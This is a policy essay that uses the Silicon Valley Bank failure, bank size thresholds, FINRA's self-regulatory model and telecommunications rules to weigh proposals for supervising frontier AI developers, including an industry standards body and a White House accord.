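Banks answer to both public supervisors and private rating agencies. Several AI proposals, including Jayapal's federal charters, borrow from that system. Customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but a bank ties up most of that money for years in loans and bonds. If many customers want their money back at once, even a bank with good loans may have to sell them at a loss. If the bank then fails, its failure can frighten the customers of other banks.

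American regulators have six main tools for preventing bank failures or limiting the damage: charters, capital requirements, examinations, stress tests, failure plans and deposit insurance. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, in March 2023 shows how most of them work in a crisis. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023), the American central bank and SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own part in the failure.

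### Charters and new banks

A charter is a licence to operate as a bank. Applicants have to show regulators a workable business plan, enough starting capital and managers with suitable experience. Regulators can judge applications on these points because they have seen thousands of banks succeed and fail. They can also enforce the charter requirement fairly easily, since a company without a charter can't offer insured deposits, and few customers would trust it with their savings.

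Like a bank charter, a developer licence would have the advantage that officials look at the people in charge before anything goes wrong. But only a handful of companies have built frontier models, so officials have little experience of what a badly run developer looks like. Customers also lose nothing obvious by using an unlicensed model, since an open-weight model works just as well without official approval.

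New bank charters are useful evidence on whether licensing would entrench today's AI companies. According to McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), an average of about 100 new banks a year opened from 1990, but only about three a year from 2010. The number of independent commercial banks fell by 14% between 2007 and 2013, mostly because so few new ones replaced those that closed or merged. JD Supra's *What are the reasons behind the decline* quotes a witness for the American Bankers Association, who told a House subcommittee that the shortage "has its roots in excessive regulation".

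In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) tested that claim by modelling decisions to open a bank between 1976 and 2013. They found that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because the economy was weak and low interest rates narrowed the gap between what banks pay depositors and what they charge borrowers.

Regulation could still account for more than the other 25%. If a weak economy and new rules would each have deterred most founders, removing either one alone would have changed little. Adams and Gramlich say that the separate effect of regulation is harder to measure. The shortage also outlasted the recession. Regulation was probably a contributing cause but not the main one, at least in the early years. By contrast, observers could underestimate the effect of an AI licence introduced during an investment boom, because it might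 seem to deter nobody until money became scarce.

### Capital and liability insurance

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to pay back, mostly money from shareholders and past profits. When loans go bad, shareholders absorb the loss before depositors do. Regulators set the minimum as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which cash and government bonds count for nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full:

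capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

At the end of 2022, SVB had $13.7 billion of common equity tier 1, the strictest category of capital, equal to 12.1% of its risk-weighted assets. Those assets were therefore about $113 billion, a little over half its total assets. The requirement was 4.5% plus a 2.5% buffer, or $7.9 billion, so SVB seemed to have $5.8 billion to spare.

That surplus depended on what counted as a loss. SVB had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were very low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. The rules let a bank of its size leave these losses out of its capital until it sold the bonds. The Federal Reserve calculates that counting the losses on bonds SVB had classed as available for sale would have reduced its capital by $1.9 billion:

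($13.7 billion − $1.9 billion) ÷ $113 billion ≈ 10.4%

SVB would still have passed comfortably. It had roughly another $15 billion of pre-tax losses on bonds it meant to hold to maturity. Those losses were larger than its common equity tier 1 capital, but neither the old nor the new rules counted them.

The AI counterpart to bank capital requirements would be compulsory liability insurance, or a bond that the developer deposits to pay for any harm it causes. Like capital, either would put the company's own money at risk, and a riskier developer would ideally have to provide more. This could work for ordinary damage from cyberattacks, because insurers already have claims to study.

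Bank regulators can set risk weights because they know how often mortgages and business loans have defaulted through several recessions. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. For a model that could cause $1 trillion of damage, a fair annual premium would be $1 billion if the chance of that damage were one in 1,000 a year, but $10 million if it were one in 100,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities, and no insurer could pay the claim anyway.

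Bank capital also covers the bank's own losses. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims are outsiders, and the developer's balance sheet doesn't change until a court makes it pay. A large bond would at least guarantee some money for victims, but small companies would struggle to post one. A $1 billion bond would equal 2% of the hypothetical rich company's annual revenue and more than three years of the low-revenue laboratory's spending.

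### Examinations and embedded evaluators

Bank examiners read internal records, interview managers and grade the bank. At the largest banks, a team of supervisors works on site all year. This is the closest precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies, one of the measures California's governor has asked experts to make recommendations on. Both examiners and evaluators can see what a company doesn't publish, and may notice bad management before it does much damage.

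Bank supervisors may identify a problem and still fail to get it fixed. According to the Federal Reserve's review, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, examiners told the bank that it was managing its liquidity (its ability to find cash when customers want it) below the expected standard, yet they continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. They later spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to address the main weaknesses, but SVB failed before they delivered it.

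The review blames a culture in which supervisors sought consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank's condition worsened. Staff said they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Scheduled examination hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly.

Embedded evaluators might start with less power than bank supervisors. Examiners can downgrade a bank and the Fed can order changes, but the FRONTIER Act sets no fine for a developer that rejects a verification organisation's recommendations. Evaluators would also have few companies to compare. SVB's 31 findings were a clear warning partly because examiners knew how many similar banks usually had.

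### Stress tests and capability tests

In a stress test, the Fed estimates how much money each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses that amount directly in setting the bank's capital requirement, so banks with larger projected losses must hold more capital. Capability tests of AI models are the natural counterpart, since they are also used to identify risks before harm occurs, but no formula converted Claude Mythos Preview's success in a simulated network attack into a required level of security.

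Both kinds of test depend on choosing the right scenario. SVB's first Fed stress test was not due until 2024, and an earlier one might well have missed the danger it faced from rising interest rates, because the Fed's main scenarios in those years combined a recession with low or falling rates.

From July 2022, SVB's own tests repeatedly showed a shortage of liquid assets. Management began arranging more funding but didn't finish in time. It also switched to less conservative assumptions, which made the shortage look smaller. An AI developer that designs its own capability tests could do the same, which is a good reason for somebody else to set the assumptions.

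### Failure plans and deposit insurance

Large banks must plan for their own failure, explaining how officials could sell or close the business without causing a wider crisis. Silicon Valley Bank filed a plan on 1 December 2022, based on its position at the end of 2021, and failed 14 weeks later. It did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility in 2022, and it lacked the arrangements for pledging assets against the loans. The Fed thinks better preparation probably wouldn't have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

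The AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to shut an AI system down, which is superficially similar to a bank's failure plan. Rehearsals would be valuable there too. But a bank's failure plan is meant to keep essential services running while the company closes, whereas an AI shutdown is meant to stop the service even if the company is solvent. Developers may need both kinds of plan. If a developer went bankrupt, businesses would still rely on its models, and somebody would have to guard the weights against theft. Neither plan would affect copies that other people already have.

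Deposit insurance repays the customers of a failed American bank up to $250,000 each, from a fund that banks pay into. Insured customers have little reason to join a run, but most of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. After regulators closed SVB, the government protected all its deposits, including those above the limit.

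This public backstop helps to justify the other tools. Because the government backs bank deposits, it has a financial reason to limit banks' risks, and banks accept supervision partly in exchange for that protection. The nearest AI counterpart would be a compensation fund that developers pay into. Such a fund could repay a hospital whose records an AI agent had damaged, but it could not prevent the damage in the way that deposit insurance often prevents bank runs by reassuring depositors, and no payment would make up for a pandemic. The public would bear much of the losses from a severe AI disaster whether or not it had agreed to, which is an argument for supervising AI developers even if they receive no public protection in return.

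### Silicon Valley Bank and the size tiers

American bank regulation relies heavily on size thresholds, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure prompted a dispute about where to set them. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, placed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 but allowed the Fed to apply the rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed divided large banks into four categories, with the lowest generally starting at $100 billion.

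SVB had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and its holding company had about $212 billion when the bank failed. Both figures were below the statutory threshold but above the Fed's, so SVB had some extra duties. But it had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and many of those duties had not yet taken effect.

| Requirement | SVB's position in March 2023 | Under the earlier rules | Would SVB have met the earlier rule? |
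|---|---|---|---|
| Count losses on bonds available for sale | Could leave them out | Compulsory | Yes, with a capital ratio of 10.4% |
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Not yet | 100% of expected outflows | No; 91% in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| Enough stable funding for a year | Not yet | 100% | Yes |
| Fed stress test | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 | Unknown |
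| Failure plan for the holding company | None | Due from July 2019 | Unknown |

The liquidity rule is the strongest evidence that the change in thresholds mattered. Under the earlier system, the full version applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB was below the asset threshold but passed the foreign-exposure threshold in 2020, so the second measure would have made it subject to the full rule. The Fed notes, however, that SVB might have kept its foreign business smaller to avoid the rule.

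The rule also would not have provided enough cash. In February 2023, SVB was about $14 billion, or roughly 17%, short of what the rule would have required, which implies the rule assumed outflows of around $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's customers withdrew, or were about to withdraw, more than $140 billion in two days. The rule could have helped earlier by making the bank publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and hold more liquid assets.

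### What the Fed blamed

The Fed's review gave four causes. SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB had become, and when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The Fed had also weakened its standards after the 2018 law, and a shift in policy had made supervisors less assertive.

Critics mainly disputed the last of these. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* doubts that the liquidity rules were designed to catch SVB's kind of problem, because they treated some of its troublesome assets and liabilities relatively favourably.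 bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous", starting with the claim about a less assertive approach. That claim rests partly on interviews, since the Fed had no formal policy telling examiners to hold back.

The failures of management and supervision are better established than the effect of any single rule. SVB had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, before Congress changed the law. But the Fed also raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed it for SVB by at least three years. When that supervision began, the team grew from about eight people to 20, but it inherited a satisfactory rating and needed time to form its own view. The Fed accepts that the blame is hard to divide on the evidence of one failure.

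Long transition periods would be an even bigger problem for AI. SVB crossed $100 billion in assets in June 2021 and failed 21 months later, before its first stress test. A developer can move from ordinary models to frontier models with one successful training run, and a two-year grace period could outlast several generations of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of counting planned research spending would help avoid this delay.

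### Staying just below a threshold

Size thresholds are popular because they are easy to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says that a single measure of size is objective and leaves little room for manipulation, but creates "cliff" effects when many duties begin at once. A company just below the threshold therefore has a reason to stop growing.

Economists have looked for this behaviour in the number of banks just below each threshold. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found some evidence of it below $10 billion. At that size, banks faced examination by a consumer regulator, limits on debit-card fees and annual stress tests. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks slightly below the thresholds increased their assets and lending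 more slowly.

The 2019 changes provide a better test because they moved the thresholds. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, examined 2016 to 2023 and found less bunching below $50 billion after that threshold was removed, and new bunching below $100 billion and $250 billion. This shift is hard to explain unless banks were responding to the rules. Several banks grew past the new thresholds, so the rules seem to have discouraged growth without preventing it.

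Some banks avoid a threshold by selling assets. An analyst quoted by Banking Dive thinks U.S. Bancorp has sold and repackaged loans to delay reaching $700 billion in assets, where stricter rules begin. These transactions reduce the bank's recorded size but transfer the loans, and any risk they carry, to others.

An AI developer might give up less by staying below a compute threshold than a bank does by staying below a size threshold. A bank that stops growing gives up profitable lending, whereas a developer that finds a more efficient training method can keep improving its models with the same compute. The developer could therefore become more dangerous without any increase in the compute that regulators measure.

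Size is an imperfect guide to a bank's risk too. The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* points out that small banks may be more likely to fail because they often depend on a narrow range of business. SVB, a large bank, had the same weakness because most of its customers were in technology and the life sciences, and many of them knew the same investors. The choice of threshold can also be fairly arbitrary. ICLE, a think tank critical of fixed thresholds, complains that Congress and regulators often failed to explain why a particular figure served the rule's purpose. Hooker made the same complaint about compute thresholds.

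### Thresholds that rise with the economy

Regulators have recently been raising the bank thresholds. In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted a rule updating some of its own. Crowe's *FDIC Final Rule Adjusts and Indexes Regulatory Thresholds* explains that they will now rise with consumer prices every two years, or sooner if inflation exceeds 8% in a year. Small, simple banks need an on-site examination only every 18 months, and in September 2026, following a new law, regulators raised the size limit for this group from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

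The larger changes are still to come. Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) reported that the Fed wanted to raise the $700 billion threshold close to $1 trillion, and to start some of the $100 billion requirements at about $150 billion instead. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed was developing a proposal to update its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. The Fed had apparently not published the proposal by then.

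Higher thresholds could encourage mergers that banks had put off to avoid new duties. Supporters say these mergers would help mid-sized banks compete with the four largest consumer banks, while critics of consolidation say they would leave customers with less choice.

A March 2026 proposal would make the rules stricter in one respect. Banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets would have to count most unrealised gains and losses on securities in their capital, as Orrick (2026) explains. This would close part of the gap SVB used, although banks would have five years to adjust. The same package would cut capital requirements at the largest Wall Street banks by about 5%, and Bowman expected the final rules by the end of the year, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

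On 4 December regulators finalised changes to a major rating system for banks. *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) describes the changes as part of a move away from non-financial considerations. They could help examiners concentrate on serious dangers. But many of the warnings about SVB concerned its governance and risk management, and examiners who look mainly at financial results may be slower to notice such problems.

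Indexing suits banks because inflation makes every bank look larger in dollars even if its share of the economy stays the same. Training compute has no equivalent index, because larger training runs are a reason to raise the threshold while better efficiency is a reason to lower it.

### Scoring a bank on five measures

Regulators use a score for the few banks whose failure could damage the world economy. *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017) describes the framework, which gives equal weight to five broad measures: size, connections to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. On each measure, a bank's score is essentially its share of the total for the world's largest banks.

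Suppose a bank has 1% of the total for size, 3% for connections, 2% for services that are hard to replace, and 1% each for complexity and cross-border business. Its overall score is:

(1% + 3% + 2% + 1% + 1%) ÷ 5 = 1.6%

That score is above the 1.3% at which a bank joins the list, though the bank's size alone would have suggested a score below it. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, and this surcharge generally rises with the score, so crossing the first threshold doesn't by itself bring the full surcharge.

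The United States also uses a second version of the score, which accounts for short-term borrowing from financial markets. The Fed's March proposal would link this version to economic growth and calculate some measures as averages over time instead of on a single date. Averages are harder for a bank to lower by briefly shrinking its balance sheet just before a reporting date.

An AI regulator could similarly combine training compute, research spending, test results, the number of users and how many businesses depend on a company's models. A developer would find it harder to hold down five measures than one. But someone would have to choose the weights, and equal weights would be no less arbitrary than a round-number threshold. Scores based on shares of a world total would also be unstable with so few companies, since one developer's score could fall simply because another had grown.

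The bank score is also meant to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, and is of little use in predicting whether the bank will fail. Silicon Valley Bank was too small and too domestic to be on the list, yet the government considered its failure dangerous enough that it protected every depositor.

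## Industry self-regulation under government oversight

In the United States, government employees examine banks, but a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), does most of the day-to-day policing of stockbrokers, who pay for it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Three leading developers have since made plans for one, but without compulsory membership or a public agency that can overrule it, the two features that give FINRA its power.

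### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public authority. Congress first allowed brokers to form such organisations in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007, when two older regulators merged. It oversees more than 3,000 firms.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Members pay fees that depend on their income, staff numbers and trading. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they may recommend to customers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most new rules after a period of public comment.

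FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and interview their staff. If they find a violation, FINRA can bring a case before its own hearing panel, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Penalties range from small fines to expulsion, which in practice stops a firm from dealing with the public.

The government's share of this work has grown. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, compared its role to keeping a shotgun behind the door, a threat held in reserve. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the SEC has since become more directly involved, increasingly determining the rules and reviewing the private body's decisions. Cato accepts that some of this was justified because the private body can fine firms and shut them out of a market.

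### What Hassabis proposed

Under Hassabis's proposal, the new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and the rules would cover any model that scored above certain thresholds, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Such a model would count as a frontier model. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. This approach could cover an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5, which the EU's compute threshold misses, and would exempt start-ups and universities with weaker models. Like any capability trigger, it can apply only after someone has tested the model.

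At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The private body would then be approving products, which is fairly close to what Amodei wants a government agency to do.

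Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the funding, because staff and computing power would be expensive.

The essay's most ambitious proposal, which takes up only half a sentence, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide this or what would happen to a company that refused.

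A coordinated slowdown may also break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back products. Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). FINRA has less trouble with antitrust law because courts have given considerable protection from antitrust suits to conduct that the SEC closely supervises. An AI body would probably need similar supervision, or an exemption from Congress, before it could safely coordinate a slowdown.

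### The Treasury's plan

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and technology companies frustrated by the government's interventions in June. Both industries would help set the standards. It remained unclear who would pay, which tests the regulator would use and what the SEC would do.

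*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) proposes that the SEC oversee a self-regulatory organisation for AI developers, although the SEC knows little about AI. It claims that no other federal agency has explicit statutory power to delegate authority to such organisations and oversee them. That claim is too strong, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for the futures industry, and Congress gave the FTC a comparable role in horse racing in 2020. In any case, the SEC's powers concern securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before anyone could make AI developers join.

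The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, presumably a version of Bessent's plan. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller summary of the same reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

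### What the companies did next

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI soon confirmed that it was working with the other two. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December, they did not appear to have launched it.

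According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

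Five days after that report, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president joined President Trump in signing the White House accord. Each company made four commitments:

1. to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including whether they break into other systems
2. to have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
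3. to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. to have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump said they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the four commitments gives one company any power over another. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no technical standards for the auditor to apply. The accord does acknowledge that legislation may eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

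Compared with FINRA, both schemes are missing most of the machinery:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Treasury-backed plan | Companies' planned authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by federal law | Not at first; later, to release a frontier model in the US | Not reported | No | No |
| Who oversees it? | The SEC | The federal government | The SEC | Nobody in government | No agency |
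| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Undecided | Not reported | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Who writes the rules? | FINRA, usually with SEC approval | The body, at first in consultation with developers | AI and financial firms would help | The authority | Each company, with joint meetings on standards |
| Who checks? | FINRA's examiners | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Undecided | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps also the authority | An internal team and an outside auditor |
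| What happens to violators? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not reported | Undecided | Nothing in the accord itself |

The accord may still have some legal force. The Cato Institute suggests that because the companies made their promises in public, the FTC could punish a company that broke them, much as it pursues firms that mislead customers. This works best for specific promises. CNA reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Because that wording states only an aim, a company whose committee met in March would be hard to accuse of deception.

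### Why delegate at all

The best argument for a private body is that most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas adds that government institutions are poorly suited to investing on the scale that the science of testing needs (summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). CAISI is a discouraging example. Its director resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job. An industry-funded body could pay more and would depend less on who was winning arguments inside the White House.

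Self-regulation is also attractive because it could be faster. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than federal rulemaking. The newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. But FINRA's own rules can be delayed, because the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed one. If an AI body had to wait that long for each new set of quarterly tests, two more sets would be due before the first took effect. To avoid this, the supervising agency would have to approve a general method and let the body change individual tests without asking.

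A standing body could also publish criteria and set deadlines, so developers would know what to expect. The government's interventions in June had neither, and Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to them. Greater predictability may explain why the idea won praise from people who seldom agree, including Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks, despite Sacks's dislike of licensing.

The Cato Institute likes the accord for a similar reason. Developers can change their methods as the technology changes, and can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. But Cato is concerned that the document leaves unclear what happens to a new developer that never signed, whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, and whether officials might respond to a bad audit with export controls. Smaller companies also had no part in writing the standards, which courts might later treat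 as normal practice for everyone.

### A body that depends on its members

FINRA's record gives some support to the charge that self-regulators go easy on their members. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. SLCG, a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits and so isn't a neutral observer, found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

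Fines would have to be far larger in AI. If breaking a rule is worth S to a company, the chance of getting caught is q and the fine is F, then the fine deters a company that cares only about money when:

q × F > S

A hypothetical AI company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If it could raise one month's revenue by 5%, or $210 million, by skipping a review and releasing a model early, and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $420 million to deter it. One of FINRA's largest penalties, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about $70 million. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, would be $1.5 billion, which is large enough.

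FINRA can deter brokers by threatening to expel them, and the threat is credible because their customers can move to thousands of other firms. An AI body might have only five members, and expelling one would cut off a large part of the economy from its models. A ban on releasing one model would be easier to carry out. If membership were voluntary, having so few members would also make the body's funding precarious, since one company could withdraw a fifth of the budget by leaving. A compulsory levy would remove that risk.

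The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, lists independence as the first of five problems such a body would have to solve. FINRA requires governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that this is enough, because outside governors can acquire conflicts of interest, and companies paying their own evaluators resembles the way banks paid for credit ratings. They would have the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but no AI company would fund the work of defining what counts as safe. This seems better than relying on the board's composition, although someone else, most likely Congress, would have to fund that work every year.

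### Secrets, access and trust

Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. FINRA has never had the second problem on the list, because examining a stockbroker doesn't produce national secrets, whereas testing a model might show that it can break into power stations. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took it over, the public would learn little, but if they stayed away, some dangers would go unexamined. The national laboratories could run the most sensitive tests, as Hassabis suggests, and the body could publish only whether each model passed.

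The third problem, legitimacy, is harder to solve through design. Frazier thinks other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than a US government agency. The Council's paper predicts that the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would be wary of an American body funded by American companies. Giving foreign institutes a part in the testing, starting with Britain's, would help. The paper also predicts that the public would distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Those questions probably belong with other regulators, since a body with five missions that each need many staff would do none of them well.

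Access is a simpler problem to solve. Developers currently decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A law could give the body a right of access to every frontier model, including those that only a developer's own staff use, whereas a voluntary body has to accept what its members offer. The last problem, that nobody has a settled way to measure safety, would affect a government agency just as much. The body could at least publish how uncertain its results are and let each approval lapse when the model changes.

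Smaller competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Cohere competes with them, so he has an interest too. But it is a problem if three companies write the tests that decide who counts as a frontier developer, even if most small firms are exempt. Hassabis's proposed seats for open-source developers would partly address this, and SEC-style approval of the rules would do more, because rivals could object in public before a rule took effect.

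### Whether the Constitution allows it

Frazier warns that supporters of delegating regulation to private bodies may not have fully addressed the constitutional barriers. American courts let private bodies help to regulate if a government agency stays in control. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because doing so was probably unconstitutional. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone-subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

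An AI body that could keep a model off the market would therefore be legally safest if it made recommendations and a government agency decided. The extra step would take back some of the time that delegation was supposed to save, but a strict deadline would limit the delay. If the body finished testing in 20 days, the agency could have the remaining ten days of Hassabis's 30-day period to confirm or reject its finding. The companies' planned authority avoids the constitutional question only because it would have no government power.

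Hassabis also sets no date for making voluntary review mandatory and doesn't say who would decide when the tests were ready. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the critics Kahn quotes, said he understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear plan for making it compulsory. Congress could set the date by statute and let the supervising agency postpone it once, with published reasons. Otherwise, the companies that benefit from a voluntary scheme could keep delaying the requirement by saying the tests needed more work.

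## How telecommunications regulation compares

Governments supervise banks largely because banks can fail. Most telecommunications rules instead deal with healthy companies whose customers have no other provider. These rules are therefore a natural model for regulating the power that AI developers hold, but a weaker one for preventing accidents and misuse.

| Tool | Problem | What a company must do | Nearest AI counterpart |
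|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum licence | Transmitters on the same frequency interfere | Keep to its own band, area and power level | None for models |
| Common carriage | Customers depend on one network | Serve anyone who reasonably asks, without unfair discrimination | A duty to sell model access to all comers |
| Interconnection | Customers prefer the network that reaches most people | Connect with rivals | A shared format for sending requests to any model |
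| Universal service | Some customers cost more than they can pay | Pay into a subsidy fund | Public computing for researchers |
| Market-power duties | One operator dominates a market | Open its network to rivals, sometimes at a regulated price | Duties for a dominant cloud or model company |
| Equipment certification | A badly made device disturbs other people's radios | Pass emission tests | A certificate of a model's behaviour |

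### Airwaves, networks and captive customers

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other. Governments therefore license many bands to one user per area, and let low-powered devices such as Wi-Fi routers share others. Two frontier models can run side by side without interfering, so an AI licence would create scarcity, whereas a spectrum licence allocates something that was already scarce.

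According to Bunk, a history website, common carriage dates back to medieval English law, where it covered ferries, wharfs and inns, which commerce depended on and which tended towards monopoly. These businesses had to serve everyone impartially, but could turn people away for a good reason, such as illegal behaviour.

American law has treated interstate telephone companies as common carriers since 1910. Under the Communications Act of 1934, printed in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request", publish its prices and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers of a "like" service. This wording allows some differences in treatment. A carrier may, for example, charge different prices for press, government and commercial messages if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers those classes reasonable.

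Interconnection deals with network effects. Without it, hardly anyone would join a new telephone company with 10,000 customers in a city where the established company has a million, because they could call only the new company's other customers. AI models have no network effect this strong, since a lawyer can use Claude even if all her clients use ChatGPT. The right to keep a phone number when changing companies is a better comparison, because it makes switching easier, and a business that switches AI models may have to rewrite and retest its software.

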